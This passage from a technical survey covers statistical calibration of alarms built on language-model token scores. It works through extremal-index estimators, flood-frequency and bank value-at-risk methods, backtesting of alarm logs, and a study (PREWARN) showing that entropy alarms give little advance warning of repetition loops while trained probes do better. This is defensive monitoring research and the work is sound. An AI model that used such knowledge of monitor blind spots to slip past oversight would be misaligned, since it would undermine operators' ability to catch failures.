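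*Inference for clusters of extreme values* (Ferro and Segers, 2003) gives an intervals estimator that does not require choosing m. It uses the gaps between successive exceedances, which here are 1, 2, 40, 1, 9 and 1, rescaled to have a mean of 1. At a high threshold, two successive exceedances belong to the same cluster with probability 1 − θ, and the rescaled gap between them is then close to zero. Otherwise the rescaled gap follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ. The mean square of the rescaled gaps is then θ × 2/θ², or 2/θ, so θ is twice the squared mean of the gaps divided by their mean square.

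*Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) gives code for a version that corrects for gaps being whole numbers:

θ ≈ 2[Σ(Tᵢ − 1)]² / [N Σ(Tᵢ − 1)(Tᵢ − 2)]

where T₁ to T_N are the gaps. The example gives 2 × 48² / (6 × 1,538), or 0.50. Ferro and Segers then use this estimate to decluster. They treat the longest gaps as breaks between clusters, and the number of breaks is θ times the number of exceedances, rounded down. Here that means three breaks, at the gaps of 40, 9 and 2, and so four clusters.

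Blocks estimators start from the false-alarm formula instead. They divide −log(share of blocks without an exceedance) by the average number of exceedances per block. In the example, four of the seven separate ten-token blocks have no exceedance, so the numerator is −log(4/7), or 0.56. Robert, Segers and Ferro (2008), in *Sliding blocks estimator for the extremal index*, slide the block along one position at a time. This reduces the estimator's variance in large samples, even though the overlapping blocks share most of their data.

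| Method | Estimate of θ |
|---|---|
| Runs, m = 1 | 0.57 |
| Runs, m = 5 | 0.43 |
| Runs, m = 10 | 0.29 |
| Intervals | 0.50 |
| Separate ten-token blocks | 0.56 |
| Sliding ten-token blocks | 0.65 |

Seven exceedances are too few, so an operator would pool the gaps from many sound answers, excluding any gap that spans two answers. Even with more data, the operator must still choose a threshold and, for the methods that use one, a run length or block size. Davis and colleagues warn that runs and blocks estimates often have large uncertainty.

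### Scores that drift during an answer

All these estimators assume a stationary series, but token entropy in reasoning often isn't stationary. *ERR+*, for example, reports that it declines in correct solutions. *ETR* (2026) measures the trend within each solution as the rank correlation between step number and entropy. Solutions where entropy falls less, or rises, tend to be longer. Scores in short, sound answers may therefore be a poor guide to scores in long ones.

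Drift in the exceedance rate within an answer can look like clustering. Suppose that in sound answers of 20,000 tokens, 1% of the first 2,000 tokens exceed a threshold but only 0.1% of the rest do, and that the tokens are otherwise independent. The exceedances then bunch together at the start, and the intervals estimator, applied to many such answers pooled together, would give a θ of about 0.6, even though no correction for clustering is needed. An operator who used that value to set an alarm for a 1.2% false-alarm rate would get a rate of about 2%.

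*Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) notes that even defining an extremal index is difficult for non-stationary series in general. A practical alternative is to vary the threshold. *A novel statistical workflow for nonstationary modelling of successive Fréchet extremes* (2025) does this for daily rainfall, using a threshold that depends on the factors that drive the extremes. For text, the threshold at each token position could be a high percentile of the scores of sound answers at that position. This would remove an average trend but not the differences between individual answers.

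### What dependence does to the tail index

Dependence mostly makes estimates of ξ less precise, and does not necessarily bias them in large samples. Resnick and Stărică (1998), in *Tail Index Estimation for Dependent Data*, proved that the Hill estimator converges to the true ξ for several kinds of dependent heavy-tailed series, including moving averages. Hill (2005), who is not the Hill the estimator is named after, extended this to a broad class that includes many series with long memory in *On Tail Index Estimation for Dependent, Heterogenous Data*, and developed a variance estimator that allows for the dependence. Both results require a heavy tail.

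Clustering can make the estimate of ξ much less precise. If 10,000 pooled exceedances come in clusters of four equal scores, they contain only 2,500 separate values, and the standard error of ξ doubles from about 0.01 to 0.02.

Clusters of unequal size raise the variance more than equal clusters with the same mean size, because the largest ones have too much influence. If S is the cluster size and scores within a cluster are equal, the variance rises by a factor of E(S²)/E(S). For geometrically distributed sizes with a mean of four, the factor is 7 and the standard error becomes 0.026. θ is 0.25 in both cases, so it doesn't determine the standard error alone. Scores in real clusters aren't identical, so the increase would usually be smaller.

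One remedy is to fit the GPD only to the highest score in each cluster. In the example with m = 5, these maxima are 3.1, 2.6 and 2.9. Cluster maxima are close to independent, so the ordinary standard errors apply, but the fit discards the other exceedances and depends on how the clusters are defined.

The other is to fit all the exceedances and measure the uncertainty with a block bootstrap:

1. Draw answers at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample.
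2. Fit the GPD and θ again, and recalculate the alarm level.
3. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and take the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

A bootstrap that resamples whole answers preserves the dependence between their tokens, including the effect of a shared prompt. For a single long answer, the bootstrap has to resample blocks of consecutive tokens, each much longer than a typical cluster. A 20,000-token answer gives only 40 blocks of 500 tokens, so the results would be rough.

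### What has been measured

Villani and colleagues carried out the largest measurement of correlation between token entropies, to check the independence assumption behind their Calibrated Entropy Score. They calculated the correlation between each token's entropy and the next one's within each of 18,705 answers. The median was 0.061, and 15.8% of answers had a correlation above 0.3 in absolute value. For tokens two positions apart, the median was about 0.03.

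Villani and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into an effective sample size, using the ratio (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The median ratio is 0.89, so 100 tokens provide about as much information as 89 independent ones. They conclude that dependence is mild in most answers.

That conclusion is reasonable for averages over short answers, but the data provide little evidence about long reasoning. The experiments capped answers at 128 or 256 tokens, and most were far shorter. With ten tokens, a correlation must exceed about 0.62 to fall outside the range expected by chance, so a moderate correlation would go unnoticed. Short sequences also bias the estimate downwards. For ten independent readings, the average estimate is −0.1 rather than 0, so the true correlation is probably higher than the median suggests.

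Some of the dependence is clearly real. If tokens were independent, about 95% of answers would fall within the chance range, but only 80.5% did. The share above 0.3 is less informative, because about a sixth of independent 20-token sequences would exceed 0.3 by chance.

The constructed series show that even a precise correlation wouldn't determine θ. The effective sample size of 0.89 describes the precision of an average, so it isn't an estimate of θ either.

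Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024) measured dependence over longer distances in *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*. They scored the first 2,000 or so tokens of long existing documents by their negative log-likelihood under Google's PaLM 2 model. They then estimated the Hurst exponent H, which is 0.5 for independent scores and higher if high scores tend to follow high scores over long distances. The typical value across types of text was 0.70. Values ranged from 0.65 for medical papers to 0.79 for computer code, except for a collection of separate mathematics questions, which had no long-range dependence (0.50).

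With H = 0.70, the correlation between scores falls only as the distance between tokens to the power −0.6. Going from 200 to 20,000 tokens would reduce the chance variation of the mean by a factor of about four, compared with ten if the tokens were independent.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also found burstiness, meaning long stretches where scores stay on one side of their average. Such stretches could produce clusters of exceedances, but they don't prove that the very highest scores cluster. Davis and colleagues point out that some Gaussian series with long-range dependence still have θ = 1.

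Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, repeated the analysis on over 240,000 articles written by three language models. Without special prompting, pretrained models produced text with somewhat more dependence than human writing, and chat-tuned models did so at low temperatures. Dependence varied much more between collections of model text than between those of human text, and the prompting method explained more of this variation than model or temperature did. An operator can therefore expect dependence to change from one use to another.

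These articles were cut to 400 tokens, so the estimates are rough, and the articles aren't step-by-step reasoning. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner also caution that H describes a collection of texts and may be unreliable for a single document.

Estimating θ for long reasoning would take little new data. With a threshold that 0.1% of tokens exceed, 300 sound answers of 20,000 tokens each would give about 6,000 exceedances, enough to compare estimates at several thresholds and positions.

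### Dependence between windows

Window scores are dependent even if the tokens aren't. Two neighbouring 2,048-token windows share 2,047 tokens, so with independent tokens their averages have a correlation of 0.9995. The correlation is still 0.5 for windows that start 1,024 tokens apart.

How much this clusters the extremes depends on the tail of the token scores. *On the estimation of the extremal index based on scaling and resampling* (2010) gives a formula for series that combine neighbouring heavy-tailed draws with weights a₁ to a_m:

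θ = max aᵢ^α / Σ aᵢ^α

where α is 1/ξ. If all m weights are equal, θ is 1/m. A single enormous token score would thus lift ten consecutive ten-token windows above the alarm level, and θ would be 0.1.

With lighter tails, a window's average is high only when many of its tokens have moderately high values, and counting windows as if they were independent gives the wrong false-alarm rate. A 20,000-token answer contains 17,953 overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens, but only nine that don't overlap. Suppose the averages are roughly normal and the alarm level is three standard deviations above their mean. Treating the answer as nine independent windows gives a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, while treating it as 17,953 makes a false alarm almost certain. A standard approximation for overlapping windows gives about 11%.

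An operator can avoid this calculation by grouping sound answers of similar length, recording the score of the worst window in each answer, and setting the alarm level from those scores. Each answer then counts once, however many of its windows overlap.

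## Lessons from flood and market-risk modelling

Hydrologists and banks have spent decades estimating rare extremes from short records, and some of their methods would suit token scores. Pooling similar data makes alarm levels more accurate, and backtesting checks whether an alarm goes off at its stated rate. Correcting for changing volatility is riskier, because a change in volatility during a long answer may itself be the failure. The biggest difference is that a high token score is only a sign that something may be wrong, rather than a damaging event like a flood.

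### Annual maxima and Bulletin 17C

Engineers often need to estimate the size of a flood that comes once in 100 years, at places with less than 50 years of measurements. Agencies using different methods could plan for different floods on the same river, so the US government has published standard guidelines since 1967. The current version, Bulletin 17C, is *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018).

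One flood-modelling method takes the highest flow in each year and fits a curve to the logarithms of these annual maxima. Hydrologists could instead use every flood above a threshold, but they would then have to decide when two high flows belong to the same flood. For floods rarer than about one in ten years, the two approaches give nearly the same answer.

Bulletin 17C uses the log-Pearson type III distribution rather than a GEV. Its three parameters are the mean, standard deviation and skewness of the logarithms of the data. England and colleagues acknowledge that flood records don't follow any one known distribution, and they chose this one because it is flexible and has done well in tests. US practice therefore uses block maxima without relying on the limit theorem to determine their distribution.

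Some of the details in Bulletin 17C would also help with token scores:

- Skewness affects the far tail much as the tail index does, and a short record gives a poor estimate of it. Hydrologists therefore combine the local estimate with a regional one.
- In a dry year, the highest flow may be close to zero, and its logarithm can distort the whole curve. A statistical test identifies such years, and the fit then uses only the fact that the flow was below some level. An operator could do the same with the low peaks of trivial answers.
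- Old records may mention only the great floods. Hydrologists can still use the years in between, because any flood above a certain level would have left a record. An operator whose old logs kept only the scores above 3 nats could likewise count the missing scores as "below 3".

England and colleagues also warn that risk accumulates. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of at least one flood during a 30-year mortgage, since 1 − 0.99³⁰ is 0.26. Similarly, a user who gets 30 sound answers from a system with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 26% chance of seeing at least one false alarm.

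Token scores are easier to measure than floods. Hydrologists rarely measure the largest flows directly, and their estimates can be off by more than 25%, whereas software computes a token score exactly. However, every year has the same length and seasons, while answers vary in length, so analysts must adjust peak scores for length before comparing them.

### Pooling similar sites

A single river gauge with 30 years of data says little about the 100-year flood. Hosking and Wallis (1997), in *Regional Frequency Analysis*, describe how to add data from similar sites. Their index-flood method assumes that the floods at all the sites in a group have the same distribution apart from a scale factor:

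Qᵢ(F) = μᵢ q(F)

Here Qᵢ(F) is the flood size that the annual maximum at site i stays below with probability F, μᵢ is the site's average annual maximum, and q(F) is the growth curve shared by the whole group. Each site needs only enough data to estimate its own average, because the shape of the tail is estimated from all the sites together.

Hosking and Wallis tested the method on simulated groups of 15 sites with 30 years of data each, and fitted a GEV by both methods. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error as a percentage of the true flood.

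| Flood | One site alone | 15 sites, same shape | 15 sites, different shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 11.8% | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| Once in 100 years | 26.9% | 11.0% | 15.7% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 56.8% | 14.6% | 23.0% |

Pooling helps most with the rarest floods. It still helps considerably in the last column, even though the sites there break the method's main assumption. The 100-year flood, measured as a multiple of each site's average, was 48% larger at one end of that group than at the other.

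A type of request could be treated as a site, and each sound answer as a year. Suppose sound answers to arithmetic problems have an average peak of 2.0 nats and sound essays an average peak of 3.0. If the one-in-100 peak on the pooled growth curve is 1.5 times the average, the alarm levels are 3.0 nats for arithmetic and 4.5 for essays. For a new type of request, 30 sound answers with an average peak of 2.4 nats would be enough to set a provisional alarm level of 3.6.

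The operator would first have to check that the types belong together. Hosking and Wallis recommend forming groups by characteristics that plausibly affect floods, such as altitude and rainfall, which needn't make the sites neighbours. They then test each group as follows:

1. Calculate the relative spread of the annual maxima at each site. They use the L-CV, which is half the average gap between two randomly chosen maxima, divided by the mean.
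2. Calculate V, the standard deviation of these values across sites, giving more weight to sites with longer records.
3. Simulate about 500 groups in which all sites have the same distribution, and calculate V for each.
4. Calculate H, the observed V minus the average simulated V, divided by the standard deviation of the simulated values.

They treat a group as acceptably uniform if H is below 1 and as definitely mixed if it is above 2. The table's group with different shapes would have an average H of about 1.8. For floods rarer than one in ten years, pooled estimates still beat single-site estimates in the simulated groups whose average H was below 2.

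The scale factor is the most doubtful assumption for token entropy. Entropy has the same ceiling for all types of request, so the peaks of essays can't remain 1.5 times as high as those of arithmetic answers near that ceiling. Multiplying also gives the wrong level if essays peak higher by a constant amount instead of a constant factor. Hosking and Wallis note that the method doesn't suit quantities that can be negative, which rules out probe logits. They suggest a version with a separate shift and scale for each site, which would suit probes better.

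Adding river sites doesn't always add much information, because one storm can raise several rivers at once. In simulations with such correlations, going beyond about 20 sites brought little benefit. Adding prompts written from the same template could likewise add little information.

### Snowmelt, storms and forks

Some rivers flood for more than one reason. In California's Sierra Nevada, winter rain causes some floods and spring snowmelt causes others, and the two kinds have different distributions. A single curve through all of them can fit badly. England and colleagues suggest that hydrologists separate the floods by cause, fit a curve to each kind and combine the curves. If the causes are independent, the chance that the year's highest flow exceeds x is

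1 − [1 − p₁(x)][1 − p₂(x)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances for each kind alone.

High token scores in sound answers also come from different sources. Suppose connectives exceed 3 nats at 0.5% of tokens, and their excesses follow an exponential distribution with scale 0.2. Content words exceed 3 nats at only 0.02% of tokens, but their excesses have a scale of 0.5.

| Level | Connectives above it, per million tokens | Content words above it, per million tokens |
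|---|---|---|
| 3 nats | 5,000 | 200 |
| 4 nats | 34 | 27 |
| 5 nats | 0.2 | 3.7 |

Connectives make up 96% of the exceedances at 3 nats but only 6% at 5 nats. An exponential curve fitted to all the exceedances would mostly describe the connectives. It would predict 0.4 exceedances of 5 nats per million tokens, but the true number is 3.9, so the alarm would go off nearly ten times as often as intended.

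Separating data into groups can make estimates less certain. *Accounting for mixed populations in flood frequency analysis* split floods into those caused by atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) and all others. The two groups had markedly different skewness, but the combined estimate had wider confidence intervals in both tails, mainly because each group had fewer floods.

England and colleagues recommend splitting a flood record by type only if there is an objective and physically meaningful way to tell the types apart, and otherwise treating it as a single population. By that standard, an operator can separate connectives from content words, because software can tell which is which as they appear. Separating harmless forks from errors would be more useful, but it requires already knowing which tokens are errors, which is what the alarm is meant to detect.

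After the split, hydrologists combine the curves because water from either source floods the same houses. An operator would do better to keep the curves separate and set one alarm level for connectives and another for content words, each allowed half of the total false alarms. A single level would have to be high enough to avoid frequent false alarms on connectives, so it could miss a moderate rise at a content word.

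### When the past stops being a guide

Bulletin 17C assumes that the distribution of floods doesn't change over time. Dams, levees and growing cities do change it, so the bulletin advises using only records from fairly constant conditions, or adjusting older flows where there is physical evidence of a change.

Climate change is harder to account for. If warming is changing the risk of floods, a curve fitted to the past century will be wrong for the next. But a river's flow can drift for decades by chance under an unchanging process, so a trend in a 50-year record doesn't prove the risk has changed. England and colleagues recommend letting the curve's parameters vary over time where there is enough scientific evidence to quantify the effect of climate. They didn't evaluate any method for doing so, and they call records with trends over several decades a "seriously unresolved problem".

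A model update is more like a new dam than a changing climate, because it happens on a known date and can change every score at once. There is therefore little reason to trust the old calibration after an update. If peaks have an exponential tail with a scale of 0.3 nats, an update that raises them all by just 0.2 nats increases a 1% false-alarm rate to 1.9%.

The remedy is also much easier than for rivers, because hydrologists can't observe the last century's flows again with a dam in place. An operator can run the same prompts through the new model, check which answers are sound, and have a new record within days.

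Changes in what users ask are closer to the climate problem, because they can be gradual and hard to distinguish from chance. Rerunning old prompts doesn't help with these changes, so the operator needs recent prompts and a test that shows when the false-alarm rate has drifted.

### McNeil and Frey's two-step method

Market losses come in calm and turbulent periods. A loss of 3% in a day is extraordinary in a calm month and fairly ordinary in a crash, so a fixed limit is too high at some times and too low at others. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, first remove the changes in volatility and then apply extreme value theory to what is left. They write each day's loss as

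Xₜ = μₜ + σₜZₜ

where μₜ is the expected loss, σₜ is the current volatility and Zₜ is a random shock that has the same distribution every day. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a GARCH model to the last 1,000 days. In this model, today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and on how surprising yesterday's loss was: σₜ² = α₀ + α₁(Xₜ₋₁ − μₜ₋₁)² + βσₜ₋₁².
2. Calculate the residual for each day, (Xₜ − μₜ)/σₜ. If the model is adequate, the residuals should be nearly independent.
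3. Fit a GPD to the 100 highest residuals and calculate z, the level that a residual exceeds with the chosen probability.
4. Forecast tomorrow's mean and volatility, and set tomorrow's limit at μ + σz.

In their example from the US stock market, the threshold was 1.215, the scale 0.568 and the tail index 0.224. These values imply that 1% of residuals exceed 2.93. With an expected loss of zero, tomorrow's loss limit would be 2.1% if volatility is 0.7% a day, and 8.8% if it is 3%. A normal distribution would put the 1% level at 2.33, so its limits would be about a fifth lower.

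McNeil and Frey tested the method on two stock indices, BMW shares, the dollar–pound exchange rate and gold. They forecast a loss limit for each day from the previous 1,000 days, then counted the breaches, meaning days when the loss exceeded the limit. They used three probability levels for each of the five series, making 15 tests in total.

| Method | Breaches of the 1% limit, S&P index (74 expected) | Tests failed, out of 15 |
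|---|---|---|
| Two-step method | 73 | 0 |
| GARCH with a normal distribution | 104 | 11 |
| GARCH with Student's t-distribution | 78 | 0 |
| GPD without the volatility model | 86 | 3 |

The two-step method came closest to the expected count in 11 of the 15 tests and tied for closest in another. But GARCH with a t-distribution didn't fail any test either, so the GPD isn't the only way to allow for heavy tails. The tests also provide little evidence about very rare events, because the most extreme limit was one that losses should exceed on one day in 200.

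The GPD without a volatility model failed only three tests, but counting breaches makes it look better than it was. Its breaches tended to come several in a row during crises, when a bank most needs the limit to hold.

Banks often converted a one-day loss limit into a ten-day limit by multiplying it by √10, which is correct if daily returns are independent and normal with a mean of zero. For the S&P index, losses exceeded the resulting 1% limit 206 times, when 74 breaches were expected. When the limit was set by simulating ten-day losses from the fitted model, there were 85 breaches. This is another reason to set the level for a window from observed window scores rather than by scaling a level for single tokens.

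### A version for token entropy

The same steps could work on token entropy, although there seems to be no published test of this:

1. At each token, compute a running mean m and a running standard deviation s from the earlier tokens in the answer, giving recent tokens more weight.
2. Calculate the residual, (entropy − m)/s.
3. Pool the residuals from many sound answers, and check that neither the residuals nor their absolute values are correlated from one token to the next.
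4. Fit a GPD to the highest residuals and calculate the level z for the target rate.
5. During generation, raise an alarm if a token's entropy exceeds m + sz.

If z is 6, the alarm level would be 1.3 nats in a confident passage with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and 4.8 nats in an exploratory passage with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Unlike DSPOT, this method adjusts for the spread as well as the mean. Mu and colleagues' rule does too, but it uses a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Fitting a tail would replace that with a multiple chosen to give a stated false-alarm rate.

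If the residuals were independent, the operator could convert a rate per token into a rate per answer without the extremal index. This would be much simpler, but it depends on the third step.

Token entropy is less suitable than market returns for rescaling by a running mean m and standard deviation s, because more than half of all tokens have almost no entropy and s can become tiny. If m is 0.005 and s is 0.01, an unremarkable entropy of 0.2 nats gives a residual of 19.5. The operator would need to set a minimum for s, and that choice would affect the tail of the residuals.

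The more serious problem, which DSPOT shares, is that the method could detect the onset of a failure but not its continuation. A bank judges the next loss relative to current market turbulence, but in long reasoning, lasting uncertainty may itself be the failure. The method would therefore need a second alarm for the signal's average over a long window.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

The limits in these tests are what banks call value-at-risk (VaR), the loss they expect to exceed with a stated probability over a stated period. A one-day 1% VaR of $10 million means losses should exceed $10 million on one day in 100. An alarm level with a 1% false-alarm rate is the same kind of number, calculated from the scores of sound answers.

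VaR doesn't say how bad the losses beyond it are. Expected shortfall does, because it is the average loss on the days when the loss exceeds VaR. If the excesses over a threshold u follow a GPD with scale σ and a tail index below 1,

expected shortfall = (VaR + σ − ξu)/(1 − ξ)

For the residuals in McNeil and Frey's example, the 1% VaR is 2.93 and the expected shortfall is 4.15. A normal distribution gives 2.33 and 2.67, understating VaR by about 20% and expected shortfall by 36%. International bank regulators later replaced the 1% VaR with a 2.5% expected shortfall for setting capital requirements.

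Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than VaR because it depends on the whole tail beyond the limit. When McNeil and Frey tested whether their expected shortfall estimates were too low, four of the 15 failed, although none of their VaR estimates had. Shortfall estimates based on a normal distribution failed every time.

DeepConf's worst-tenth measure has the form of an expected shortfall, since it averages the lowest 10% of window confidences in a solution. But it summarizes the windows of a finished text, whereas a bank's expected shortfall is a forecast of future losses. DeepConf also needs no fitted tail, because the worst tenth of a long solution contains plenty of windows to average.

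The main reason for using expected shortfall doesn't carry over to token scores. Banks care about the size of the excess because a loss of $20 million is twice as bad as a loss of $10 million. Token entropy doesn't measure harm in this way, so a token at 4 nats isn't twice as bad as one at 2 nats and may be harmless. Expected shortfall still has a statistical advantage, because an average of several high scores depends less on any one token than the peak does.

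### Testing an alarm log

Banks have to backtest their value-at-risk (VaR) models, which means checking them against what happened afterwards. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) explains that with an accurate model, breaches (losses larger than the VaR estimate) occur at the stated rate and one breach doesn't make another more likely. Kupiec's test checks the rate, and Christoffersen's test checks for clustering.

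Suppose an operator sets an alarm to flag 1% of sound answers. Reviewers then confirm that 1,000 consecutive answers were sound, and the log shows 12 alarms among them. Kupiec's statistic compares the observed rate a with the promised rate α, for I alarms among T answers:

2 log{[(1 − a)/(1 − α)]^(T − I) × (a/α)^I}

With a = 0.012 and α = 0.01, the statistic is 0.38. For an accurate alarm, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time, so this alarm passes easily. Any count from 5 to 16 would also have passed, so the test can't rule out a true rate somewhat above or below 1%.

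Christoffersen's test groups the answers by whether the previous answer set off the alarm. The first and last answers in this log don't set off the alarm.

| | Next answer flagged | Next answer not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| After an alarm | 4 | 8 |
| After no alarm | 8 | 979 |

The alarm rate is 33% after an alarm and 0.8% otherwise. The test compares how well these two rates fit the log with how well a single rate of 12 in 999 does. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is 21.7, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84, so the alarm fails the test. The log contains four pairs of consecutive alarms, whereas 12 alarms placed at random would produce about 0.13 on average.

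An operator should check what the clustered answers have in common. For example, one user may have sent a series of coding requests, and the alarm may go off on a third of sound code but rarely on anything else. The overall alarm rate would then be correct, but that user's rate would be far too high.

Christoffersen's test compares only neighbouring answers. On a busy server, requests from thousands of users are mixed together, so similar requests may never be next to each other. Campbell points out that any test of independence detects only the kind of dependence it was designed for. For an alarm log, it would make sense to run the test separately for each user and compare alarm rates across types of request.

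Regulators used a simpler scheme based on the number of breaches in 250 trading days, where an accurate 1% VaR should produce 2.5 on average. Up to four breaches had no consequences, five to nine raised the bank's capital requirement in steps, and ten or more required the bank to fix its model. An operator could use similar bands to decide when to investigate an alarm and when to recalibrate it.

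Backtests of value-at-risk (VaR) models often miss bad models. According to Campbell, if a bank reports its 3% VaR as its 1% VaR, Kupiec's test has only a 65% chance of detecting the error with one year of data, and about a 90% chance with two.

Alarm logs grow faster than trading records, but very low false-alarm rates are still hard to check. An operator needs about 1,000 sound answers to have an 80% chance of noticing that a rate intended to be 1% is really 2%, and about 100,000 to notice that a rate intended to be one in 10,000 is really two in 10,000. Extreme value theory lets an operator set an alarm threshold for the one-in-10,000 rate from 1,000 answers, but those answers are too few to confirm that the threshold is right.

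### A sign of harm is not a harm

Banks know each day's profit or loss, so they can count breaches without judgement, but an alarm log doesn't show which answers were sound. Suppose 5% of answers are failures, and the alarm flags half of them and exactly 1% of sound answers. It then flags 3.45% of all answers. An operator who tested that figure against the intended 1% false-alarm rate would reject an alarm that works as intended.

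When a river rises above a levee, the damage depends on the height of the water, so a model of extreme water heights also describes the risk of damage. A high token score, however, may mark an error or just a harmless choice of wording, so even a perfectly fitted tail gives only the frequency of high scores, not of failures.

Suppose a share π of answers are failures, and the alarm flags a share d of the failures and a share f of the sound answers. The share of alarms that are real failures is

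πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The tail fit determines only f, which is 1% in every row below.

| Answers that are failures (π) | Failures flagged (d) | Alarms that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 61% |
| 5% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 3% |

All three alarms would pass both backtests on sound answers, but in the last row, a reviewer would read roughly 33 sound answers for every failure.

The case for extrapolating is weaker for token scores than for floods. Engineers have to estimate very rare floods, even with little data, because those floods do the most damage. A model's failures don't necessarily have the highest token scores. If most failures have scores that one sound answer in 50 also reaches, the operator needs an accurate estimate of that one-in-50 level. A few thousand sound answers are enough to find it by counting, without extrapolation.

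A known false-alarm rate is still useful. With 100,000 sound answers a day and a 1% rate, an operator can expect reviewers to read about 1,000 false alarms a day, and can change the level to fit the staff available. Two scores are also easier to compare if both flag the same share of sound answers. Calibration needs only sound answers, which are usually much easier to collect than examples of rare failures.

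Flagging 1% of answers at random would meet the required rate too, so the operator also has to measure how many known failures the alarm catches.

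## Alarms during generation for unsafe turns and other failures

An alarm can flag almost every failed answer but go off too late to prevent the failure. In a careful test on repetition loops, an entropy alarm had a nearly perfect AUROC but gave advance warning of only about one loop in nine. Trained probes did much better on two of three models. Developers rely on trained scores to detect unsafe text, and there appears to be no published test of whether peak token uncertainty identifies unsafe answers.

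### Judging, detecting and warning

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, distinguish three tasks for software that scores every token:

- Response classification gives a verdict on the finished answer.
- Failure detection raises an alarm while the failure is under way.
- Early warning raises an alarm before the onset, which is the first token of the failure.

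Suppose a user is reading a 1,000-token answer as it appears, and the model starts giving harmful instructions at token 400. An alarm at token 300 can prevent the instructions. An alarm at token 450 comes after the user has seen 50 tokens of them, and one at token 1,000 helps only someone who reviews the answer later.

The simplest alarm goes off at the first token whose score reaches a threshold, which may come long before the peak score. An answer sets off the alarm only if its peak reaches the threshold, so the false-alarm rate depends on the peaks of sound answers and rises with length. DeepConf's stopping rule works the same way with window averages, and SPOT does so with a threshold that it keeps updating.

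AUROC doesn't measure when an alarm goes off. To demonstrate this, De Negri and colleagues changed the token scores of three trained probes in two ways that kept each answer's peak and gave the same AUROC. When they erased every score except the peak, the first alarm came before the onset in 1 to 2% of the failures that set off the alarm. When they shuffled the scores within each answer, the first alarm came before the onset in 95 to 96% of them.

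They point to a similar problem in hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but only 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis.

### A test on repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues propose PREWARN, a test that sets each alarm's threshold on one set of answers so that no more than a chosen share of the sound answers raise an alarm. It then compares the alarms in a second set with the marked points where failures begin.

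They applied it to repetition loops, where a model repeats a phrase or pattern until it runs out of tokens. Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each wrote ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts, mostly on mathematics, code and medicine, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Another language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every test answer that had reached the limit. The reviewers confirmed 97 to 99% of the loops but moved the onset in 8 to 26% of them. The main test set had 116 loops from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral.

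The table gives the results for a false-alarm budget of 5%. The fourth column counts only loops that set off the alarm.

| Model and alarm | AUROC | Loops that set off the alarm | First alarm before the onset | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, windowed entropy | 0.997 | 100% | 11% | 536 tokens after onset |
| Apertus, random alarms | 0.890 | 32% | 25% | 985 after |
| Apertus, trained probes | 0.998–0.999 | 100% | 66–72% | 172–232 before |
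| Llama, windowed entropy | 0.966 | 84% | 12% | 964 after |
| Llama, random alarms | 0.881 | 29% | 34% | 632 after |
| Llama, trained probes | 0.995–0.999 | 100% | 58–66% | 137–236 before |
| Mistral, windowed entropy | 0.993 | 97% | 8% | 496 after |
| Mistral, random alarms | 0.903 | 35% | 17% | 1,254 after |
| Mistral, trained probes | 0.992–0.995 | 99% | 26–39% | 44–108 after |

Random alarms that flag each token with the same small probability still have an AUROC of about 0.9, because loops run to the token limit and so have more chances of an alarm than most sound answers. A rule that flags only the last token of an answer that reaches the limit has an AUROC of 0.999 or more on all three models, although its alarm always comes too late to be a warning.

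The entropy alarm gave about as many advance warnings of loops as random flagging did. On Apertus, the entropy alarm warned of 11% of all loops and random alarms warned of about 8% (0.32 × 0.25). On Llama, both warned of about 10%. The entropy alarm seems to do worse than chance partly because random alarms miss most loops altogether.

A larger false-alarm budget produces earlier alarms. On Apertus, the share of first alarms that came before the onset rose as follows.

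| False-alarm budget | Windowed entropy | Random alarms | Trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 22% | 43% |
| 5% | 11% | 25% | 66–72% |
| 10% | 16% | 28% | 75–80% |

The probes are linear and read the hidden state at one layer. De Negri and colleagues trained them to score high from 256 tokens before the onset onwards, so that they would learn to respond before the loop was visible. In some versions, they also trained small additions to the layers below the probe, which requires running the text through those layers a second time. On Apertus, these additions raised the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that the probe flagged from 19% to 52% at the same layer. The share of loops with a first alarm before the onset rose only from 66% to 70%, because most of the extra flags fell in answers that the simpler probe had already flagged.

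On Mistral, even the best probe usually raised its first alarm after the loop had begun. De Negri and colleagues suggest that the signs of a coming loop may be weak or absent in that model. The probes still detected nearly every Mistral loop, so their alarms could be used to cut a loop short.

The better results also have limits. On Apertus and Llama, loops typically begin after a sound answer would have ended, so the probes may partly be detecting length. On programming and medical prompts from sources left out of training, the simpler Llama probe flagged only 20% of loops in advance. Its false-alarm rate there was 0.3%, well below the intended 5%, so a threshold set for those prompts would probably have caught more.

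### Why the entropy score has to be inverted

A model in a loop is usually very confident, because the text so far shows exactly what comes next. If it has written the same sentence five times, each token of the sixth copy is almost certain. An alarm for high entropy would treat the loop as the soundest part of the answer. De Negri and colleagues therefore use a score that rises as entropy falls:

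score = 1 / (1 + average entropy of the last S tokens)

An average of 0.30 nats gives a score of 0.77, and an average of 0.02 gives 0.98.

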